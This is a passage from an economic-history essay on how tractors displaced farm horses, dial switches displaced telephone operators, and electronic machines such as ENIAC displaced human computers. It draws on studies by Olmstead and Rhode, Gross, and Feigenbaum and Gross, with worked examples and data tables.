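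The Farmall stood high enough to pass over growing plants, and the farmer could adjust the distance between its wheels to fit the rows. It also had a power take-off, a shaft that let the engine directly drive the moving parts of the implement behind. A horse-drawn harvester had to drive those parts from its own wheels as they rolled.

Rival makers copied the design, and further improvements let tractors take over more of the work still done by horses. Allis-Chalmers introduced rubber tyres in 1932. Farmers had kept horses for hauling on roads because tractors with steel wheels did it poorly. Rubber tyres let a tractor haul and travel between scattered fields, and in some uses they raised its pulling efficiency by as much as 50%. Within six years, 95% of new American tractors had them. Olmstead and Rhode conclude that by the early 1940s most farms no longer needed horses for any task.

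If their limited range of uses held tractors back, wheat farmers should have bought them first and corn farmers only after the Farmall. Gross tested this with census data on about 1,000 counties in the Midwest. Between 1925 and 1930, the share of farms with tractors grew by 0.4 percentage points more for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat. The amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940 the pattern reversed, and corn counties caught up.

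Differences between counties could easily have causes other than the tractor's design, but the pattern held when Gross allowed for farm size, the number of horses, mortgage debt, climate and New Deal spending. New corn-picking machines alone don't explain it either, at least in Iowa, where about 55% of farms had a tractor by 1940 and at most about 10% had a mechanical picker. The most direct evidence comes from the 1940 census, in which farmers reported the age of their newest tractor. It was often a model from before 1930 in wheat counties, while in corn counties it was more often one made after 1935.

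The historian Sally Clarke argues instead that corn farmers could not get credit for tractors in the 1920s, and that New Deal programmes later made borrowing easier. Gross replies that farmers in the Dakotas were among the first to buy tractors despite a wave of foreclosures, and that around 1930 about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car while only 25% had a tractor. Shortage of money surely delayed some purchases, but it does not explain why wheat farmers bought tractors first.

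Gross estimates that if corn counties had taken up tractors as fast as wheat counties, about 32% of Midwestern farms would have had one in 1930 instead of 26%. By 1940 the difference would have nearly vanished. The limited uses of early tractors thus slowed the replacement of horses in the corn belt for about a decade.

In the South, cotton still had to be picked by hand because nobody had a working machine for it. Landowners in most southern states secured pickers through year-long contracts with tenant families. A landowner who ploughed by tractor still had to keep the families for the harvest, so the tractor saved little. Tractors spread much earlier in Texas and Oklahoma, where cotton was also picked by hand but growers could hire migrant pickers for the season.

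### Breeders gave up before farmers did

Only 7% of American farms had a tractor in 1925 and 23% in 1940, so the change looks slow by that measure. Olmstead and Rhode find a much faster change by treating the horse as capital equipment that takes three years to produce and then works for many more.

Suppose a horse has n years of work left, its work is worth v a year and its upkeep costs u. Leaving out interest and the value of the carcass, the most a buyer should pay is:

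P = n × (v − u)

A breeder will raise a colt only if this price P covers the rearing cost C. A farmer who already owns a horse can ignore C, because that money has already been spent, and will keep the horse as long as v is above u.

In an invented example, a horse works for 10 years and costs $150 to rear and $100 a year to keep. If its work is worth $120 a year, the horse sells for $200 and breeding is profitable. If a tractor reduces the value of that work by 7%, to $112, the price of the horse falls by 40%, to $120. Breeding then loses money and stops, but owners keep their existing horses working because the work is still worth more than the upkeep.

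Olmstead and Rhode measured the ratio P/C for each year from 1910 to 1960. They call it "Dobbin's q", after a traditional name for a farm horse and Tobin's q, the ratio of the market value of a company's assets to their replacement cost. They estimated rearing costs by adjusting a 1912 government survey for later changes in the prices of grain, hay, labour and land. They found that a lasting 10% fall in P/C reduced the number of colts relative to all horses and mules by roughly 7 to 9% over about three years.

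The inflation-adjusted price of a grown horse fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925. Breeders quickly cut back. In the six states that Olmstead and Rhode examined, the number of licensed stallions and jacks (male donkeys, used to breed mules) peaked around 1915. By the mid-1920s, it was typically less than a third of what it had been a decade before. The Department of Agriculture warned in 1931 that the country was producing only half the colts it needed to keep its horse and mule population steady.

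This also explains why the number of all farm horses and mules peaked in 1918 and the number of working ones in 1923. Breeders were producing fewer colts, but those born in earlier years were still growing up and starting work. The average age of horses and mules then rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 in 1935.

By the mid-1920s, horses supplied only 15 to 30% of the pulling power that farmers added each year, though more than nine farms in ten still had no tractor. Farmers' purchases had shifted heavily to machines while most farms still relied on horses.

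### Cheap horses slowed the tractor

Tractors got much cheaper in the 1910s and early 1920s, but horse prices fell nearly as fast, so the saving from switching stayed small. Historians who compared the costs of the two in a given year often found little difference, and some puzzled over why tractors replaced horses at all. Olmstead and Rhode answer that falling horse prices had brought the costs close together. The small difference reflected a period of adjustment and did not mean that farmers would keep using horses.

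The effect was strongest in the South. Only 1.3% of farms in Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor in 1925, but horse prices there had halved since 1920 because cities and northern farms were getting rid of their animals. California dealers who took horses in part payment for tractors shipped the horses to southern buyers, partly to keep them off the local market.

Many farmers used both. The national figures, from Olmstead and Rhode, show how the mix changed:

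| Farms with | 1940 | 1954 |
|---|---|---|
| Horses or mules, no tractor | 53.0% | 17.4% |
| Both | 18.6% | 20.4% |
| Tractor, no horses or mules | 4.5% | 37.6% |
| Neither | 23.9% | 24.7% |

In 1940, four out of five farms with a tractor still had horses or mules. Some farmers kept them out of habit or affection, but Olmstead and Rhode think most kept them for jobs the tractor could not yet do. That share counts a farm with one horse the same as a farm with a full team, but tractors provided about 65% of pulling power in 1940, up from 11% in 1920, and 97% in 1960.

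At first, few of the displaced animals went to slaughter. About 314,000 horses and mules disappeared from farms in 1940, and federally inspected plants slaughtered 19,000 of them, or 6%. The share rose later but never reached half. The horse population shrank mostly because old horses died and nobody replaced them.

### Comparative advantage and upkeep

People often argue that a worker who is worse than a machine at everything can still find useful work, because the worker has a comparative advantage in the tasks where the machine's relative lead is smallest. An example with invented numbers, a farm with one horse and one tractor, shows where this argument is right and where it fails.

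| | Cultivating, per day | Hauling, per day | Hauling given up for each acre cultivated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tractor | 8 acres | 80 ton-miles | 10 ton-miles |
| Horse | 2 acres | 10 ton-miles | 5 ton-miles |

The tractor is better than the horse at both cultivating and hauling. But the horse has a comparative advantage in cultivating, because using it to cultivate an acre gives up only 5 ton-miles of hauling, while using the tractor gives up 10.

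The farm has four acres to cultivate each day and sells whatever hauling it can do. With only the tractor, cultivating takes half the day, and the tractor hauls 40 ton-miles in the other half. If the horse cultivates two of the acres, the tractor finishes the other two in a quarter of the day and hauls 60 ton-miles in the rest. The horse therefore lets the farm sell 20 more ton-miles, twice as much as the horse could have hauled itself.

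Now suppose the horse costs 60 cents a day to keep, half for feed and half for stabling and care. If hauling sells for 5 cents a ton-mile, the extra 20 ton-miles bring in $1.00, and the farmer keeps the horse. If cheaper trucks and tractors bring the price of hauling down to 2 cents, the same 20 ton-miles bring in 40 cents, and keeping the horse loses the farmer 20 cents a day. The table is the same at either price, so the horse still has its comparative advantage in cultivating, but at the lower price the farmer is better off without it.

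Farmers can use comparative advantage to choose a job for a horse they already keep and feed, but it does not guarantee that the job will pay for the feed. The economist Wassily Leontief later compared human workers to horses. Economists still dispute the comparison, in large part over whether people's work could also come to earn less than their upkeep costs.

The example also shows that the price of hiring a tractor limits what a horse can earn. By cultivating two acres, the horse saves a quarter of a day of tractor time, so a farmer who can hire a tractor will never value the horse's work at more than a quarter of a day's hire. Such hiring was common. In studies from 1915 to 1922, at least 40% of tractors did some work for other farmers. Every improvement that made a tractor-day cheaper lowered the most a horse could earn, even though farm horses had been getting stronger because breeders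 had selected for weight and pulling power since the late 19th century.

### Why cheaper feed did not save the horse

Tractors also made horses cheaper to keep. They raised farm output and reduced the number of animals to feed, which both lowered the price of feed, the largest expense of keeping a team. Horses could have stayed in use if their upkeep had fallen as fast as the value of their work.

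One reason cheaper feed did not keep horses in work is that feed was only part of their upkeep. In the example, halving the price of feed lowers the horse's upkeep from 60 cents to 45, but its work is still worth only 40. Stabling and the labor of looking after the animal cost as much as before.

Looking after horses took a great deal of time. A horse needs food, water and cleaning every day, including the many winter days when it has no work, while a parked tractor burns no fuel. The Department of Agriculture estimated that by 1944 tractors were saving American farmers 940 million hours of field work a year, compared with 1917 to 1921, and another 760 million hours of animal care. The second saving is almost 45% of the total, and comparing how fast a horse and a tractor can plough misses it entirely. Farmers still spent 792 million hours on their horses and mules in 1944. By 1960 this had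 fallen to 109 million, while repairing and maintaining tractors and related equipment took about 100 million extra hours.

Growing feed took labour too, about 1.1 billion more hours a year in 1917 to 1921 than in 1944. It also took land. A grown farm horse ate the crop of about three acres a year, and between 1880 and 1920 farm horses and mules ate the output of about 22% of harvested American cropland. A farmer who gave up a horse could plant those acres with something to sell, or put cows on the pasture. By 1960 farmers had turned about 79 million acres of cropland and most of another 80 million acres of pasture to other uses. Because the land had these other uses, feed could get cheaper but not nearly free.

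Low crop prices also directly reduced demand for horses. They made feed cheap, but they made ploughing less valuable because each ploughed acre earned less.

Speed also mattered, because ploughing and harvesting have to be done within a few weeks. Two horses might plough an acre more cheaply than a small tractor but still not finish the farm in time. Many farmers who bought a tractor used it to work more land. In one study from the Dakotas, 44% of buyers did so, adding an average of 139 acres. Larger farms gave farmers more reason to use tractors.

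Horses disappeared from American farms even though farmers wanted more pulling power. The total on these farms grew more than four and a half times between 1910 and 1960, while cropland barely changed. Under the railways, a similar growth in demand had created work for horses, because they still made the short trips that trains did not. Once farmers had tractors, they could do almost any job more cheaply with another tractor than with horses.

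### The people who had driven the teams

The tractor displaced people only partly, because it still needed a driver. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 it had reduced the labour American farms needed by at least 3.44 billion hours a year, equivalent to about 1.7 million full-time workers. That is about a quarter of the number still working on farms that year, and 27% of the fall in farm employment since 1910. The true share may be larger, because they chose cautious assumptions. Their estimate excludes, for instance, any contribution tractors made to mechanizing the harvest after 1944, although many of the new harvesting machines worked best behind a tractor. They also calculate that without tractors the country would have had at least 956,000 more farms in 1960.

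## Telephone operators, 1889 to 1978

The automatic telephone switch had only one job, connecting calls, but it took even longer to spread than the tractor, which spread slowly at first because it could do only some of a horse's jobs. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the switch in 1889. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network through regional companies known as the Bell System, installed its first dial telephones in 1919 and converted its last manual local exchange in 1978.

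In each city that converted to automatic switching, most of the jobs for young local operators disappeared almost at once. But the country had more operators in the 1970s than in 1920, because people still handled long-distance calls, enquiries and the private switchboards of offices and hotels.

### At the switchboard

Every subscriber's line ran to a local exchange, which typically served up to 10,000 subscribers. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes how operators handled a call. A lamp on the switchboard lit up, and an "A" operator answered and asked for the number. Sometimes she could connect the call herself by plugging a wire into the right socket, but usually she passed it to a "B" operator, who rang the other subscriber and completed the connection. A call to another exchange could also need a "tandem" operator in between. At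 busy times an A operator handled 200 to 300 calls an hour and a B operator 800 to 1,000. The A operator also timed calls and wrote the billing tickets.

AT&T hired young, white, American-born women almost exclusively, and hired no Black operators until after 1940. Up to 40% of operators left each year, so a large number of women held the job over time. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) estimate in *Answering the Call of Automation* that about one in seven white American-born women born around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

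### Why big cities were a problem

Each new telephone subscriber added more work for operators than the last. A network with N subscribers has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs of callers, which is more than a billion for 45,000 subscribers. As a city grew, more calls had to pass between exchanges and through several operators, who had to reach more sockets and learn more exchange names.

Feigenbaum and Gross treat the cost of manual switching as rising with the square of the number of subscribers. This is probably too steep, since most pairs of subscribers never spoke to each other. In the industry figures they reproduce, the average telephone carried about 1,860 calls a year in 1907 and 1,720 in 1922, and companies employed 12.7 people per million calls in both years. These national averages cover all staff, so they could mask rising costs in the largest cities, but they rule out anything like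 a quadratic rise across the whole network.

A 1930 AT&T memo warned that if growth continued, within a few years the company would need most of the young women it considered suitable as operators.

### How the dial divided the work

In Strowger's system, as engineers later developed it, the caller turned a dial, and each turn sent electrical pulses down the line. The pulses moved a series of selectors at the exchange until they completed a circuit to the other telephone. In Bessen's terms this was partly automation and partly self-service, because it split the operator's task between a machine, which made the connection, and the caller, who entered the number.

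The switch handled only local calls. Operators still connected long-distance calls, gave out numbers, dealt with emergencies and served anyone without a dial telephone. AT&T's engineers predicted in 1917 that the switch would reduce the number of operators in large cities by 70 to 80%.

### Why AT&T waited until 1919

AT&T began experimenting with automatic switching in 1902, but its first trial systems saved little money and gave no better service than operators did. Its equipment did not match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s.

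Feigenbaum and Gross argue that interdependence also held AT&T back. Interdependence is the degree to which changing how one task is done forces changes in other tasks. AT&T had built its business on the assumption that a person would answer every call, so removing that person disrupted much else:

- The company needed another way to time calls and bill for them.
- It had to supply new telephones, rewire exchanges and sometimes put up new buildings. Because cities converted piece by piece, it also needed special switchboards to pass calls between dial and manual exchanges.
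- Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, followed by four digits, and a dial had only ten positions. AT&T solved this by printing letters beside the digits, so that callers could dial the start of the exchange's name.
- Subscribers had to learn to dial, which some of them resented, and the company had to find new ways of helping those who got into difficulty.
- Dial service replaced wages with the cost of machinery, which changed the accounts on which AT&T based its prices. Regulators had to approve any new prices.

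A simple model shows how such connections can make a good machine unprofitable. A firm carries out n activities, and each one involves a task of its own plus a task that all of them share, here call switching. Each activity would cost 1 per unit of output before any savings. Automating either of its two tasks saves α/2. Using the same method for both tasks, whether manual or automatic, saves β. Leaving out a factor for the total number of activities, the cost of each activity is:

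| What the firm automates | Cost | If α = 0.2 and β = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − β | 0.85 |
| Only the shared task | 1 − α/2 | 0.90 |
| Everything | 1 − α − β | 0.65 |

The values in the last column are invented. With these values, automating only the switchboard raises costs, even though the machine does the task itself for less than operators do. Automating everything lowers running costs a good deal, but the firm must pay for n + 1 changes instead of one.

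The model assumes that mismatched methods are costly, so it cannot show that they were costly at AT&T. The company's archives do document the long list of adjustments, and census records show that local telephone companies hired more clerks, mechanics, electrical engineers and managers after they converted. This evidence is not enough to tell how much of the 30-year delay was due to interdependence and how much to poor switches.

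Thousands of independent telephone companies set up after Bell's original patents expired in 1894, and a new company could design its exchange around the automatic switch from the start. If interdependence had been the only obstacle to adopting the switch, many of them should have done so. Only a handful did in the first 25 years, which suggests that the early switch was not very good value even for a company with no existing system to rebuild.

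### Why the last exchange waited until 1978

Once AT&T started introducing dial service, it converted the big cities quickly. Dial service reached 32% of Bell telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940. By then, 98% of the 50 largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had at least some dial service. The share was 79% for cities ranked 51 to 100, 31% for those ranked 101 to 500, and 7% for the rest.

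Small exchanges gained much less from automation. They spread the cost of the equipment over fewer calls, and one operator could do several jobs without passing calls around a large room. If manual costs rose with the square of the number of subscribers, an exchange half the size would save only a quarter as much. The true difference was probably smaller, but fixed costs alone would have made small places the last to automate. There were many such places, since more than 40% of Americans still lived in rural areas in 1940. The last manual exchange served Santa Catalina Island in California, which had about 2,000 people.

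Size only partly explains when places converted to automatic switching. Some independent rural phone companies bought automatic switches early because they had trouble staffing a switchboard around the clock. The managers of AT&T's regional companies made their own decisions, so similar places could convert many years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, got dial service in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, did not get it until 1939.

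### Regulation, depression, war and wages

AT&T was a regulated monopoly for most of this period. Regulators limited its return on capital, which may have left it little reason to cut costs but gave it grounds to ask for higher prices when it bought machinery. Newspapers often reported a rate increase when a city converted to automatic exchanges. Britain and Australia, where state postal services ran the telephones, were just as slow to automate. Both opened their first automatic exchanges in 1912, but Britain closed its last manual exchange in 1976 and Australia in 1991.

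The foreign comparison is evidence against American regulation as the cause of the delay, but not against monopoly, because the state services had no competitors either. Conversable Economist, a blog that summarizes the research, raises the possibility that AT&T would have automated faster with competition. Feigenbaum and Gross think it more likely that competition would have made automation less profitable, because rivals would have split the market and each company would have had fewer calls over which to spread the cost of the machinery. They point to research showing that cement plants were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns when they faced more competition. In 1907 AT&T had many rivals and served only 51% of American telephones, yet it kept its operators. This fits their view, although the switches of the time were also poor.

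The Great Depression and the Second World War slowed the rollout, and wartime limits on copper nearly stopped it, but these disruptions explain only part of why it took 59 years.

AT&T also mentioned a shortage of operators and rising wages in its documents. Cities where more young women already had jobs did not convert sooner, as they should have if a general shortage of labour had driven the change. But the share of young women working as operators did rise before a city converted, so the shortage seems to have come from AT&T's own growth.

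### The loss of entry-level jobs

To measure how the switch to dial service affected employment, Feigenbaum and Gross needed to know when each city converted, but AT&T had no complete list. They combined a 1937 company record with reports from more than 26,000 newspaper pages. Their main sample is 2,846 cities that had no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had switched to dial by 1940. They left out larger cities, which converted one exchange at a time, whereas smaller cities usually changed over in a few minutes.

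They then used the full US censuses of 1910 to 1940 in an event study, a method that lines cities up by the time since their cutover and compares them with cities that had not converted. In simplified form, the equation is:

Y = Σ βₛDₛ + city effect + year effect + population controls

Y is an outcome such as the number of young operators in a given city and year. Dₛ equals 1 if the city had its cutover s years ago and 0 otherwise, so βₛ measures how much the outcome has changed since just before the cutover. The city effect removes permanent differences between cities, and the year effect removes national trends. Because larger cities converted first, the population controls allow large and small cities to develop differently.

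After a cutover, the number of white American-born women aged 16 to 25 working as telephone company operators fell immediately and permanently by 50 to 80%. This removed nearly 2% of all jobs held by this group. Because operators usually stayed only a short time, the cutover may have eliminated what would have been a first job for 10 to 15% of the women in the most affected age groups.

Yet the share of young women with jobs did not fall. The estimated change is +0.03 percentage points, against an average of about 40%. Because the standard error is 0.43 points and the lost operator jobs amounted to only 0.66 points, the data make a fall as large as the loss itself unlikely but cannot quite rule it out at the usual 5% level. They do rule out the much larger fall that would have followed if the lost wages had hurt other local businesses.

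### Where the next cohorts worked

The women who would have become operators mostly went into offices and restaurants. The figures below are changes after a cutover, in percentage points of all working women in each age group:

| Occupation | Ages 16–25 | Ages 16–20 | Ages 21–25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.51 | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typist, stenographer or secretary | +0.52 | +0.49 | +0.55 |
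| Restaurant worker | +0.81 | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty parlour worker | +0.12 | +0.12 | +0.11 |

Typists and stenographers earned about as much as operators, but restaurant workers earned less. Women in their early twenties therefore did about as well as before, while teenagers more often ended up in lower-paid work. The average pay level of teenagers' occupations fell by about 2%.

Feigenbaum and Gross considered possible reasons why employment held up. Dial service did not create other jobs for young women in the telephone industry. It did not make calls cheaper, and it saved a business less than an hour and a half per telephone each year, so it can hardly have raised output elsewhere. Young white women's share of office and restaurant jobs did not rise, which suggests they were not pushing other people out of those jobs. The researchers did not find lower wages either, but the wage data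 are too thin to reliably show a change of up to 10%.

They conclude that employers found new uses for women whom the telephone company no longer hired. Economists use the term "new work" for tasks or job types that are new to an industry. Most of the growth in secretarial jobs after a cutover was in local industries that had not employed secretaries or typists before. For example, a doctor might hire a stenographer to take notes on patients, a job that already existed elsewhere but was new to the doctor's office.

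This is good evidence for secretaries, but there is no such pattern for restaurant workers, who account for more of the gain. Demand for office workers was also growing across the country, so the operators' replacements entered the job market at a good time. The comparison between cities removes the national trend from the estimates, but it cannot show what would have happened without that growth.

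Fewer alternative jobs opened up for young women in cities that depended on manufacturing, probably because factories there mostly hired men. In the cities where the economy shrank most at the start of the Depression, young women's employment did fall after a cutover, and it fell further where the slump was worse.

### Women who already had the job

Following individual operators was harder, because most women changed their surnames when they married and researchers usually match census records by name. Feigenbaum and Gross used FamilySearch, a public website where people build family trees and attach historical records to their ancestors. A descendant who knows that Daisy Fay became Daisy Buchanan can attach the census entries under both names to one page.

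This let them follow 16,253 operators from 1920 to 1930 and another 11,220 from 1930 to 1940, between a sixth and a fifth of those they were looking for. They weighted the sample to make it more representative. They compared operators in cities that converted with operators in cities that did not, and compared both groups with working women of similar age and family situation from the same neighbourhoods.

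Ten years on, operators whose city had converted differed from the comparison groups as follows:

| Outcome | All ages | Aged 26 or over at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Still a telephone company operator | 8 points less likely | 12 to 14 points less likely |
| Working at all | about 4 points less likely | about 7 points less likely |

Among those still working, operators from converted cities were about 10 percentage points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. On average, they worked in occupations that paid 5 to 6% less than the ones they would otherwise have held. This figure is based on typical earnings in each occupation, so it leaves out any pay cuts within an occupation. Few of the women found other jobs with the telephone company or on private switchboards, and some of the older ones moved away.

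The losses look small compared with the 50 to 80% fall in the number of young operators because most operators would have left within ten years anyway. Even where nothing changed, only about a quarter stayed that long, so AT&T could shed much of its workforce by not replacing women who left. The minority who had made a career of it suffered most. A government survey published in 1933 found that 51 of 78 displaced operators in two cities had work a year later, though many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

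Timing partly explains the contrast with the next cohorts. A girl still at school when her city converted could learn to type instead, while an operator of 35 had already spent years on a skill that only telephone companies and a few large offices wanted.

### What happened to the remaining operators

Dial service changed who worked as an operator before it greatly reduced the total. Telephone companies employed 182,000 operators in 1930 and 153,000 in 1940, but the number on private switchboards in other industries rose from 23,000 to 41,000 over the same decade. The combined total fell only about 5%, while the share of Bell telephones with a dial nearly doubled. The operators who stayed in telephone companies were older and did harder work, such as handling long-distance calls. Young white American-born women made up about two thirds of telephone company operators in 1920 but little more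 than a quarter in 1940.

The occupation later grew again, because more calls created more of the work that local switches could not do. CNN's *411 is going out of service for millions of Americans* (2023), citing official data, puts the peak at around 420,000 operators in the 1970s. That is more than twice the 1940 total for telephone companies and private switchboards combined, though definitions may have changed between the two counts.

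Other technologies then removed that work too. From 1951, Bell companies let callers dial long-distance numbers themselves. Directory assistance lasted longer, until people could look numbers up online. The Christian Science Monitor's *Changin' Times* reported in 1999 that AT&T would move 750,000 toll-free listings to its website, displacing 900 operators in four states. In the Washington Examiner's *Here's the 411*, the head of an industry firm said that use of directory assistance had fallen by 90% since 1996. AT&T stopped offering operator services and directory assistance on its internet-based home phones in January 2023, according to its *Operator and Directory Assistance is ending*. It told Fox Business, in *Phone company ends 411 services for some customers*, that nearly all of these customers could look numbers up online. Customers with traditional landlines kept the service. Bessen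 notes that some of the work on private switchboards passed to receptionists.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002* counted 46,420 telephone operators in the United States. Later editions counted 29,290 in May 2005, 14,890 in May 2011 and 4,600 in May 2023. In May 2023, hospitals and doctors' offices employed over three times as many operators as telecommunications companies did.

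The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fastest declining occupations* of August 2026 has the newest figures, though it uses a slightly different series. It lists 3,500 telephone operators in 2025 and projects 2,500 in 2035. A separate category, switchboard operators and answering-service staff, still had 35,400 workers. Displacement is therefore total for switching local calls by hand and nearly total for telephone company operators, but still partial for workers who answer and route calls.

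## Human computers, from the 1790s to the 1960s

Until the middle of the 20th century, a computer was usually a person. Observatories, armies and research laboratories employed people to carry out long calculations by hand or with a desk calculator, following a mathematician's plan. Electronic computers eventually took over nearly all of this work, whereas the dial telephone left operators with long-distance calls and enquiries for decades. The amount of calculation then grew enormously, but people did almost none of it.

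### Calculation as factory work

In 1793 the French government asked the engineer Gaspard de Prony for new tables of logarithms and trigonometric functions, more accurate than any before. It was planning a national land survey in which surveyors would divide a right angle into 100 parts instead of 90. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so people who multiplied long numbers relied on printed tables of them. De Prony took the idea of dividing the work from Adam Smith's description of a pin factory. According to the history of mathematics website MacTutor, de Prony boasted that he could manufacture logarithms as easily as pins.

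According to *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, the first of De Prony's three groups was made up of four or five mathematicians, who chose the formulas. The second group, seven or eight trained calculators, worked out the starting values for each sheet and checked the results. The third and largest group only added and subtracted. In 1801 De Prony put the number of computers at 60 to 80, and in 1832 he put it at 150 to 200, but the payroll for late 1795 lists only 18 computers and checkers. A friend of his said that some of the computers were hairdressers who had lost their work when the Revolution changed fashions, though there may have been only two or three. The groups finished the tables in about three years, but the money ran out before anyone printed them in full.

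The Mathematical Tables Project divided the work even further. It opened in New York in 1938 under the Works Progress Administration (WPA), a federal agency that created jobs for the unemployed. At its height it had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians, according to MAA's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but could not find work as a mathematician, led the committee that turned each calculation into worksheets. According to NIST's *Prehistory*, a history from the US standards institute, most of the staff only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two people did all the division. Many did not understand negative numbers, so they used black and red pencils to distinguish positive from negative numbers. A notice on the wall told them to add two numbers of the same colour and pass mixed pairs to another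 group.

Most computing offices worked differently. Before 1938 they mostly employed well-educated assistants who could work on their own, as Grier (1998) points out in *The Math Tables Project of the Work Projects Administration*. The size of the project's staff is also a poor guide to how much labour the tables needed. Desk calculators were fairly common by then, but a history by the US National Security Agency explains that the project worked mostly with pencil and paper because it had to employ as many people as possible.

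### How to calculate one entry

De Prony's third group used the method of differences. In a table of logarithms, the gap between one entry and the next changes slowly and regularly, so a person can build the table by repeated addition. In the example below, a senior calculator fills in the row for 1,000 and tells the computer to increase the second difference by 0.0000000009 at each step.

| Number | Logarithm | First difference | Second difference |
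|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.0000000000 | 0.0004340775 | −0.0000004334 |
| 1,001 | 3.0004340775 | 0.0004336441 | −0.0000004325 |
| 1,002 | 3.0008677216 | 0.0004332116 | −0.0000004316 |
| 1,003 | 3.0013009332 | 0.0004327800 | −0.0000004307 |

Once the row for 1,000 is complete, the computer works as follows:

1. Add the first difference to the logarithm. This gives the next logarithm, 3.0004340775.
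2. Add the second difference to the first difference. This gives the next first difference, 0.0004336441.
3. Add 0.0000000009 to the second difference.
4. Move down a row and repeat, until the sheet reaches a number whose logarithm the senior calculators have already worked out. Compare the two values.

The true logarithm of 1,003 ends in 30, so rounding has already made the last digit wrong by two. Table-makers therefore calculated with extra digits. De Prony's staff calculated sines to 25 places so that the tables could be printed to 22.

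The Tables Project used a different formula for the natural logarithms of large prime numbers, which Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)*, sets out:

ln n ≈ [ln(n − 1) + ln(n + 1)] / 2 + 1 / (2n² − 1)

The numbers on either side of a large prime are even, so their logarithms can be found by adding the logarithms of smaller numbers. Calculating the prime's logarithm then takes an addition, a halving, a division and another addition. Staff then checked the results by taking the differences between successive entries, because a single wrong entry disturbs the differences around it in a recognisable way.

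None of these steps requires a human computer to know what a logarithm is. A stored-program machine, which keeps its instructions in memory along with the numbers, can do the additions, count the rows and test whether it has reached the end of the sheet. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted by Jack Copeland, the mathematician Alan Turing compared this kind of loop to an aeroplane circling an airfield, with the pilot asking for permission to land after each circuit. Turing had already concluded from his theoretical work that a machine could carry out any process that a person could do by following fixed rules, as human computers did.

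Human computers did more than follow rules. Turing noted that they could usually judge by common sense how accurate an answer was, and that with a machine, mathematicians would have to prove limits on the error instead, so this task passed to a different occupation.

### Machines that still needed a computer

Office machines had sped up arithmetic for decades without replacing the people who did it. In a 1909 comparison by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk with an adding machine took a minute and a half to add figures that took nine minutes by hand. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, also describes a 1946 contest in Tokyo between an abacus champion and the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan. The abacus champion averaged 75 seconds to add 50 numbers, and the calculator operator averaged 120. A person had to enter every number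 on either device, which limited how much a faster mechanism could help.

The differential analyser, a machine that solved equations with rotating parts, saved much more labour, but on a narrower range of problems. Turing said it could handle almost any ordinary differential equation, the kind that describes a shell in flight. It could hardly handle partial differential equations or large sets of simultaneous equations. Like the Fordson tractor on a corn farm, it did some jobs very well, but people still had to do the others.

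ENIAC, which engineers at the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army between 1943 and 1945, was electronic and could handle many kinds of problem. The Army wanted it for firing tables, the booklets that showed gunners the correct angle for each distance. Even with 200 women calculating, one table took about a month, according to the National Women's History Museum's *Women and Computing*. Weik (1961), in *The ENIAC Story*, gives these times for calculating the path of a shell that is in the air for 60 seconds:

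| Method | Time | Speed relative to desk calculator |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled person with desk calculator | 20 hours | 1 |
| Differential analyser | 15 minutes | 80 |
| ENIAC | 30 seconds | 2,400 |

Penn Engineering's *The Need for Speed* puts the desk calculation at 12 hours, which would make ENIAC 1,440 times as fast.

ENIAC cost the Army $486,804. The university paid its human computers about $1,620 a year, according to the American Physical Society's article *December 1945*. If each worked 2,000 hours a year, a trajectory that took 20 hours to calculate by hand cost about $16 in wages. The price of ENIAC would therefore have paid for about 30,000 trajectories by hand, which ENIAC could calculate in 250 hours.

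This leaves out electricity, maintenance, the people who ran the machine and the time needed to prepare each problem. ENIAC had no stored program at first, so staff had to set switches and plug in cables for each new problem, which could take weeks. In 1948 they converted ENIAC to run from stored instructions, so the cables could stay in place. Even if the extra costs were ten times the purchase price, ENIAC would have paid for itself within about 2,750 hours, provided the Army had enough trajectories to calculate. That is a little over six months at the 100 trouble-free hours a week that Weik reports for its later years. The Army switched ENIAC off in October 1955 because newer machines cost far less to run.

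Nordhaus compares the price of calculation with the price of labour over a longer period. One unit of his measure is roughly what a person can calculate by hand in a second. The figures are the hours of wages needed to buy a million units:

| Method or period | Hours of wages |
|---|---|
| By hand | 278 |
| Machines of 1900–1939 | 31 |
| Machines of the 1940s | 3.2 |
| Machines of the 1950s | 0.07 |
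| Machines of the 1960s | 0.003 |

Nordhaus warns of large errors in the estimates of the cost of calculation before 1945, but the fall in cost after that is far too large for those errors to explain. By the 1960s, ten seconds' wages bought as much calculation as a person could do by hand in about seven weeks of full-time work.

### From calculating to programming

*When Computers Were Women* (Light, 1999) reports that nearly 200 women calculated trajectories for the Army during the war, and that six of them became ENIAC's first programmers. The American Physical Society's article says the university hired nearly 100, so the six were roughly 3 to 6% of the group. One of the six, Frances Bilas, had previously operated the differential analyser (Computer History Museum, *ENIAC*).

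ENIAC's managers had expected scientists to do the difficult planning and the women to translate it into machine settings. But nobody yet knew how to program such a machine. *Women Were First Computer Programmers* (Women's eNews, 2012) describes how the women had to return to the underlying mathematics, tell hardware faults from programming mistakes, and invent methods as they went. Some scientists eventually left the entire job to them.

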